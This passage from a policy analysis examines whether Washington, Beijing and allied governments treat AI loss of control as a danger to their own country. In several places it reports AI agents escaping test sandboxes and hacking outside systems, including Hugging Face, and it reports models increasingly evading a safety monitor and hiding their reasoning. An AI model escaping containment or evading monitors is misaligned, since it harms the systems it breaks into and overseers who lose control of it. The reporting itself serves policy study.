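The Two Moonshots exercise addressed racing more directly. In its scenario, China launches a crash programme to reach AGI. Over six sessions, Predd and colleagues found that players who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China, while those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold China's back. Belief in the danger went with restraint, though mainly among players who thought the danger mattered more than a Chinese lead. The exercise cannot show whether the belief caused the restraint, because players who already favoured competing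 with China may have been quicker to play down the risk.

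## Has the argument changed policy in Washington and allied capitals?

In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to worry more about moving too slowly than about imperfectly aligned AI. By the end of September President Donald Trump had persuaded six companies to promise that their models would not accidentally hack anyone. The American government pays more attention to keeping AI under control than it did, but none of its published executive actions limits how fast anyone may develop it. The table compares five statements and decisions using the same questions.

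| Statement or decision | Does it name loss of control? | Does it treat it as a danger to the United States? | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy, January | Only as "imperfect alignment" | As a smaller risk than moving too slowly | No, it calls for speed |
| National security memorandum, June | No, but it asks for "controllable" AI | No, the threats are adversaries and unreliable suppliers | No, it orders faster adoption |
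| Trump's remarks, September | No | No, the danger is losing to China | No |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Partly, as alignment and unintended hacking | Not in its reported terms | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November | Partly, as autonomous military action | As a risk both countries should avoid | No |

### From "opportunity" to secret reviews

Early in 2026, the White House was still trying to play down AI safety. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. He reminded his audience there that Vice President JD Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

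In May, the government arranged to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp break with the earlier approach of beating China without guardrails. The immediate cause seems to have been Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public over safety concerns. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), it belonged to a new class of models that could find cybersecurity flaws extremely quickly, and it was the first to cause panic. Officials had good reason to fear such a model even if it fully obeyed its users.

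Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, and officials then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it in September. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the talks to such incidents. Outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers test for loss of control or only for whether models can help people hack.

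### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Katzke and Futerman had warned that pursuing a decisive advantage could provoke an attack. The memorandum directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens the United States but does not address how foreign governments might react to American AI.

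The memorandum allows security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Trump told them to give priority to research on those qualities. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A superintelligence that nobody could constrain would fail that test. But the requirement applies only to systems that agencies adopt, not to a company's training run, where many researchers expect loss of control to begin.

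The memorandum deals more with who else might control the government's AI. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers if a supplier withdraws its product during a war. But a developer who discovered a dangerous fault in a military model could also need federal approval to switch the model off. The government would then have to notice the fault, or believe the developer, in time to act.

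Commentators have interpreted the memorandum in incompatible ways. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in *Small Wars Journal*, describes a shift in priority from governance to adoption. Michael Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a more cautious government, though Klare is considering the memorandum together with the executive order. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says the purpose is to manage the government's dependence on technology that private companies own. The *Small Wars Journal* reading is more convincing on the pace of development, since the memorandum's stated policy is to "accelerate the development and use of AI" and nothing in it limits how fast companies may build more powerful systems. CFR's reading best explains the clause about suppliers. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which would be an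 obvious place for anything officials may have written about a superintelligence escaping control.

### "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed him. Trump was not persuaded. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He then told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" on 24 September, hours before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

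The Department of Justice can prosecute a company after its AI has done harm, which may deter carelessness. Trump's answer makes sense if American AI can do nothing worse than break the law, but prosecution would be useless against a system that people had permanently lost control of.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more cautious than the president that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A prompt warning from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking a runaway American system for an attack. Of the American proposals, this one comes closest to the argument that superintelligence threatens the state that builds it, because it allows for the possibility that a country's own AI could draw it into a crisis. But notification would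 be equally useful if terrorists misused AI, and the proposal would not commit either side to slowing AI development.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House said China had agreed to use the term too. An American official who reports discussing superintelligence with China may therefore have discussed chatbots, drones or any other use of AI.

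### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it again, and an independent committee of the company's board is to receive the results.

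The June memorandum has nothing like the clause on unintended hacking. In the months between the two documents, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and these incidents are by far the most likely reason for the clause. The promise to monitor alignment during training also matters, because a system could escape before its developer offered it for sale.

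A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still race as fast as it liked. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The text acknowledges that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

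The White House has since followed up. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026). Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that Trump regards AI as a security problem, but doesn't show which kind. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House gave the six companies until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors. These deadlines make the Accord more than symbolic, but the required steps concern how companies check their systems and don't limit how powerful the systems may become.

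### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it without going into a definition. Bessent was more specific afterwards, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

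Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI extends one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It addresses the real danger that commanders in a hurry will let machines decide when to fight. But it only limits what people may delegate to AI, so it doesn't cover a system that has escaped control and acts without being given authority. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

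Bessent also insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The administration evidently sees no contradiction in agreeing with China about human control while trying to beat it in AI. Advocates of the self-endangerment argument would say that the competition makes control harder to keep. Neither Trump nor Bessent said anything in Shenzhen to suggest that they accept this.

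### Congress

Some members of Congress describe loss of control more directly than the White House does. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance a bill that would require advanced AI models to have a "kill switch". He warned that, in the worst case, AI able to improve itself might operate beyond effective human control, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

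Kennedy was talking about American products, so he accepts that the danger could come from his own country's AI. However, his bill would leave companies to decide when to use the switch. He said it would apply to anyone who wants to "sell" an advanced model in the United States, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only to design its successor. The bill is also hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, under which companies should not be able to switch off the AI that American forces rely on.

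Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. He had asked for unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any single member can block, so the outcome doesn't show how a majority would have voted. A more informative indication is his own assessment that "there's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," as quoted in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

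By 1 October, a Republican objection had also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had predicted this, saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Hugging Face attack was apparently not enough to make it act.

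Of the bills before Congress that September, Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence went furthest towards stopping dangerous training. Josh Hawley's bipartisan bill covered national security, civil liberties and jobs. Senators from both parties expected none of them to advance before the elections. Each party was also divided internally. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found Democrats generally keener on strict rules but members "all over the map".

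The Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas, which he cannot veto and which could reveal what officials have been told about loss of control. But candidates campaigned mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the new Congress could regulate AI heavily without addressing the race to superintelligence.

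### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei set out what he wanted from Congress in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

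The waiting period would slow development more if models were already improving quickly. If a new generation normally took six months, a wait of two to three months would make each one take between a third and a half longer. If AI systems were producing a much stronger successor every two weeks, the same wait would cut the pace to between a fifth and a seventh of its former speed. The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion, when control is most likely to fail, far more than it would slow ordinary progress.

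Amodei accepts that American companies could build something they cannot control, and he wants the law to slow them down, but he does not say that racing is self-defeating. He opposes a general pause. In September he called for a slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". His plan resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety, except that the government could force companies to do so.

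Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because, as Roytburg had pointed out in September, only a few well-funded companies could easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification. Anthropic also went public in November, which gave it more reason than usual to look responsible and to want fewer rivals.

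But a company can benefit from a rule that the country needs anyway, as a large airline may benefit from strict safety inspections. Sacks's charge about Amodei's motives does not show that a model can safely build its successor without a delay. A month earlier, safety advocates had accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a draft that the company had been circulating in Congress would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Critics thought the draft was too weak. Since it would rarely have stopped anyone, it is harder to suspect Anthropic of wanting to use it to crush competitors.

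Anthropic also made a small sacrifice by postponing training of its next model for at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Voluntary restraint by one company cannot achieve what Amodei wants the law to achieve.

### Britain and the European Union

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has been more explicit about loss of control than any of the American documents. In his annual speech in October 2025, its director general, Ken McCallum, said the service had to start thinking about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He added that he was not predicting a Hollywood film, and that AI might cause harm unintentionally. The warning came nine months before the Hugging Face attack became public, so it cannot have been a response to that incident.

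McCallum named the danger and treated it as a threat MI5 might have to defend Britain against, but he did not ask anyone to slow AI development. Such a request would have been odd coming from him, because American or Chinese companies would probably build the systems he was worried about.

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than older ones. These results bear directly on whether a government could tell that it was losing control of an AI system. However, the institute is a research body and cannot order a company to stop.

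The European Commission can do more. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But the Commission is a regulator, not a security service, and some lawyers think the law exempts this kind of research. A successful case would limit what the companies can sell in Europe, but it would not stop them from training a superintelligence in the United States.

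### What best explains the changes

The American government has not, in any published decision, called the country's own race to superintelligence a threat to the United States or offered to slow down if its rival does. A government that had accepted the self-endangerment argument would presumably do both. Bessent's notification proposal and Kennedy's bill each reflect part of the argument, but both men could support these measures while wanting the United States to win.

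Cyber risk fits the record better. The tests that began in May followed the alarm over Mythos, before the Hugging Face attack was known, and the Accord's hacking clause followed the summer's disclosures. But those incidents were both cyberattacks and failures of control. An official who read about them might have concluded that companies need better security, or that people are starting to lose control of AI. Either conclusion could have produced the same clause.

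Company lobbying probably affected the form of the response more than its timing. A voluntary agreement with no new legal duties suited both the companies that wanted to avoid regulation and an administration that dislikes it. The agreement fell well short of what Amodei, the industry's most visible campaigner, was asking for.

Domestic politics may explain why Trump wanted a signing ceremony five weeks before the midterms, when the public was anxious about AI and his party did not want to legislate. This is an inference from the timing, as nobody has published a record of why the White House acted when it did.

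The briefings described earlier could have influenced policy in ways that these documents don't show. Officials who had already heard that AI might escape control may have taken the July incidents more seriously. Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey took that danger seriously, and many still worked for the government. The annex to the June memorandum is classified and the review framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether such views have affected either. In public, at least, the administration treats loss of control as a fault that companies should find and fix while the AI race continues.

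## Does the Chinese government treat loss of control as a threat to China?

Chinese officials discuss loss of control more openly than the White House does. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping, as quoted by MIRI, told a conference in Shanghai that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Four months later the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. But the main official texts mostly describe a danger to humanity or a danger to China from American technology. None says outright that a Chinese superintelligence could endanger China, and none tells Chinese companies to slow down.

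### What "controllable" can mean

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A policy on AI *anquan* could therefore be meant to stop a machine from escaping its operators' control, protect a network from hackers or keep criticism of the Party out of a chatbot's answers. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he warns that the word often blurs the line between extreme risks and more ordinary ones.

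"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that people can stop the AI, that the state or the Party decides what it may do, or that China does not depend on a foreign supplier that could withdraw it. For years, Chinese leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they were thinking mainly of national security and sovereign control, and much less of whether the technology itself was safe.

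A system can be controllable in one sense but not in another. A chatbot that runs on Chinese chips and never criticises the Party would satisfy the censors and the advocates of self-reliance, but people could still lose control of it if it could copy itself out of its data centre. An American model that perfectly obeys its American operators is under human control, but Beijing does not control it.

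The political meaning has shaped the rules that Chinese companies must follow. The China Media Project, a research group, examined standards that the country's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. Sample questions treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none. A model can pass this kind of test by declining to answer, so passing is not evidence that its operators could switch it off.

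Sometimes the context shows which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the plenum's decision lists the phrase alongside food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and deals with online content elsewhere. He concludes that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public. But they did not say which threats. Later, an official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

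The meanings of "loss of control" also overlap. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Even a Chinese leader who cared only about keeping the Party in power would have reason to fear an AI that nobody could control. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Chinese leaders might therefore be receptive to the argument that uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the state that builds it, although they could also respond by tightening control over companies and building superintelligence anyway.

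### Who issued the warnings

In American memos, a statement on AI attributed to "China" may come from the head of state or a committee of engineers. The table lists the main texts from the past two years and the authority of each.

| Text | Who issued it | Authority | Who or what is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator | Voluntary guidance | Humanity, from future AI |
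| Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech, January 2025 | A vice premier | Political statement | All countries, from reckless competition |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | Voluntary guidance | Humanity and Chinese society, from AI in general |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | The internet regulator, jointly with other agencies | Specific demands on developers | Users, from the agents they use |
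| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | The leader of the Party and the state | Sets the direction for officials, but is not law | Humanity |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | The minister of state security | Signed article | The Party and China, mainly from hostile people and foreign technology |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | The internet regulator | Voluntary guidance | People, from AI agents and robots |
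| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | Signed essay | Humanity |

The texts that describe AI escaping control in the most detail have the least authority. Xi's statements are the most authoritative, but they are general enough to support many different policies.

### The safety frameworks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the first framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control. Western researchers describe loss of control in much the same way.

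Version 2.0 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing any of this. Katzke and Futerman's case against racing also depends on machines improving faster than engineers can learn to control them. But they think a race would make such a leap more likely, whereas the framework treats it as a technical hazard.

The framework's remedies are technical too. Sheehan and Singer report that it calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures would help against an agent that malfunctions in an ordinary way, but would probably fail in the framework's own worst case, where a system suddenly becomes far more intelligent and seeks power, because that system would have reason to disable the switch.

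Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy. According to another expert interpretation, which the regulator published on its website, the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Still, loss of control is one of nearly 30 risks in the framework, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern.

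They also think the framework is aimed mostly at Chinese readers. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. This domestic focus is the best evidence that part of the Chinese state worries about China's own AI systems. The framework tells Chinese developers to install circuit breakers, which its drafters would have had little reason to do if they had feared only American AI.

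The frameworks are voluntary, but they can lead to firmer rules. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second, it began recruiting organisations to write a standard on grading risks. It also issued guidelines in September 2025 for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that these do not explicitly address the most extreme risks.

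The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. Developers must improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. That phrase could describe either an agent that deletes a company's files or one that hides from its makers, so the guidelines do not show that the regulator was thinking of superintelligence.

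Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that it focuses on autonomous agents and AI with a physical body, such as robots, and calls loss of control a core risk. Two years earlier, officials had treated loss of control as a possibility they could not rule out.

### Ding's rhino and Xi's horse

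At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer than any framework to describing an AI race as dangerous in itself. "If we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue", he said, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He offered to help write rules through the United Nations, so that AI would be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's Box".

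Ding blamed competition and included China among the countries it endangered. He did not say what the rhino was, and it could have been an uncontrolled AI, a war or an unstable world economy. China was also behind the United States in AI, so it had an obvious interest in asking everyone to compete less.

Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the United Nations, was more specific in September 2026, when he urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation. His concern resembles the argument that a race could provoke a rival into attacking, but he was talking about weapons, not superintelligence.

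Chinese officials have also compared AI to a horse. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council against letting it become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". In July 2026 Xi compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily.

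Xi's speech at the World AI Conference is the most authoritative Chinese statement about control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". A science ministry committee had used that wording in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. The explicit call to prevent loss of control is more specific, since it concerns AI's behaviour and not only who owns it or what it says.

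Two days later, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, 新华社 (Xinhua), explained that Xi did not want to shackle AI and that safety was supposed to help the industry develop in a healthy and orderly way. It also repeated Xi's objection to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, evidently a criticism of American export controls. An official who read both would learn that AI must stay under control and that China must keep building it.

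### Chen Yixin's six dangers

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and secret police agency, published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). He listed six dangers, and AI escaping human control was not one of them. The financial news site 金融界 (Jinrongjie) sets out the list in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

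Chen puts political security first. He says more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June, and warns that hostile forces are using fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the system. He puts cyberattacks second, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has entered an age of "AI versus AI", with serious risks for China's infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that either model had been used to attack China.

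The third danger is spying, including leaks by Chinese people who type sensitive information into foreign chatbots. The fourth is a foreign monopoly on technology, which Chen blames on export controls and closed models. The fifth is disruption to how China is governed, for example when nobody can say who is responsible for an automated decision. The last is the changing nature of war, and here he cites the AI that the United States and Israel used against Iran.

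In most of these cases, somebody hostile is using AI against China or denying China access to it. Chen's responsibility problem comes closest to loss of control, but it concerns unclear accountability, which is far less serious than a system that fights its operators. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion column, Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

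The omission is striking because Chen had recent examples, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face two months earlier. But American security professionals also ranked misuse above loss of control. A spy chief's job is to deal with hostile people, so Chen's list may reflect his ministry's duties more than the government's overall view. The CAC, a separate agency, had warned about loss of control less than two weeks before.

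Chen's article supports one premise of the self-endangerment argument, that American progress in AI alarms Beijing. It gives less support to the hope that alarm will lead to restraint, because Chen would answer the American threat with stronger defences and better Chinese AI. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He wants China to mobilise resources across the country, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, highlighted his call for a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

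He also argues that whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to fall behind in AI.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Party explains its thinking to its officials. On 16 November 2026 it published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (Qing Yuan), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The essay describes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. It then warns that, "more alarming" still, frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

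This includes most of the technical argument that Western advocates of caution make. The essay adds that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considers the essay's language about existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that the essay could be read as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for a slowdown. The post also notes that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can mean a looser "intelligence burst", which might refer to rapid progress in general rather than to AI that improves itself.

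These interpretations are compatible. Sheehan's point is about the strength of the language and where it appeared, and he seems to be right. Editors of a Party journal would presumably not print a warning about human extinction if they thought the leadership would find it absurd. But permission to discuss a danger is much weaker evidence than an order to act on it. The looser translation makes little difference to the central claim, since in either translation AI could acquire the wrong goals and threaten human survival.

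The essay's remedies are surprisingly mild for a danger of that size. 求是网 (Qiushi's website) published them separately on 27 November as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), without the passage about human survival. It says governments should draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but also leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because rival blocs cannot agree on everything, it says they should begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. If an intelligence explosion could come within a few years, this plan may reach the most dangerous subject too late.

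Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and says this has made it hard for the great powers to work together on military AI and joint risk assessments. Qing Yuan does not accuse China of racing. The essay calls for AI to be spread more widely, not cut back. It criticizes the fact that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models, and proposes that developing countries receive computing power and training.

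The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Beijing may have wanted to show before negotiating that it took the subject seriously, although nobody has published evidence of this. Even if it had that motive, the essay's warning could also be sincere.

### A Chinese model that got round its sandbox

In August 2026, according to Reuters, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox run by the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed test environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. A government that feared its own country's AI would presumably react to such an incident.

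Kimi K3 was awkward to criticise. Zhou Li (周, 2026) presents it as part of a collective breakthrough by Chinese companies in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, and says it came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. Moonshot had also published the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, so anyone could download, change and run it, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing could recall the copies.

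The test does not prove that Kimi K3 disobeyed its instructions. The British institute has told other models to try to escape weak sandboxes, and a model that succeeds under such instructions has only shown that it can escape. But that ability would make a disobedient model difficult to contain.

No Chinese official appears to have answered the British finding directly. The closest response came on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five AI risks to reporters. 界面 (Jiemian), in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), reports that Wang said "extreme loss-of-control" risks were emerging and that several technology giants had disclosed incidents in which models bypassed sandboxes and attacked real systems outside them. Wang named no model, but the description fits the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents better than Kimi K3, because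 Reuters does not report that Kimi K3 attacked anyone.

Under the last of the five risks, Wang accused "individual countries" of using false reports about model tests to smear other countries' technology. The accusation could be a reply to the British institute, American evaluators or both. If it was aimed at the British, the regulator publicly disputed the test of a Chinese model while accepting similar evidence about American ones. After the Hugging Face attack, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (钟 Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, had blamed America's weak attention to safety, which cannot explain a Chinese model's behaviour.

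Chinese officials may have responded privately, and the new framework appeared only a few weeks later. They also had a reasonable argument for open weights. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. But the Kimi K3 episode did not lead the authorities to say publicly that a Chinese system could threaten China.

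China's existing checks might not have caught the problem. Companies must put public AI services through a government security review and register them before launch, so Kimi K3 must have passed that review if Moonshot offers it to the Chinese public. But the review's questions about socialist values test what a model says to users. They don't test what it can do to the computers around it, as a sandbox does.

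### Whether any of this slows Chinese AI

The security review can delay a product, but it applies to services that companies offer to the public, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally to help design the next one. None of the texts in the table limits computing power, requires a waiting period between generations of models or bans fully autonomous AI research.

China may pass stronger AI laws. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. So far, Beijing has preferred small steps. Concordia AI says a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI gave developers no new binding duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has not rushed to write binding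 laws and exerts its influence through TC260. New export controls followed in October 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Export controls also would not limit what companies build within China.

Meanwhile, national policy pushes towards faster development. The State Council, China's cabinet, has a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. The plan promotes automated research and engineering. Most of that work has nothing to do with AI designing better AI, but the plan does not suggest that the government is generally reluctant to hand research to machines. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its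 risks, in both words and actions.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between control and growth in Chinese policy has shifted back and forth, depending on how leaders see the economy and China's technological position. If leaders loosen rules when they feel behind, an American sprint to superintelligence would make Chinese restraint less likely. The success of models such as Kimi K3 could make restraint more likely if leaders feel freer to regulate when China is catching up.

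These texts therefore give an American official only limited reason to expect that China would keep to a pause. They suggest that Beijing would be willing to talk about loss of control, since Xi has already told his officials that it matters, but they contain no example of China giving up an AI capability because of that risk.

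## How do Chinese experts and companies receive the argument?

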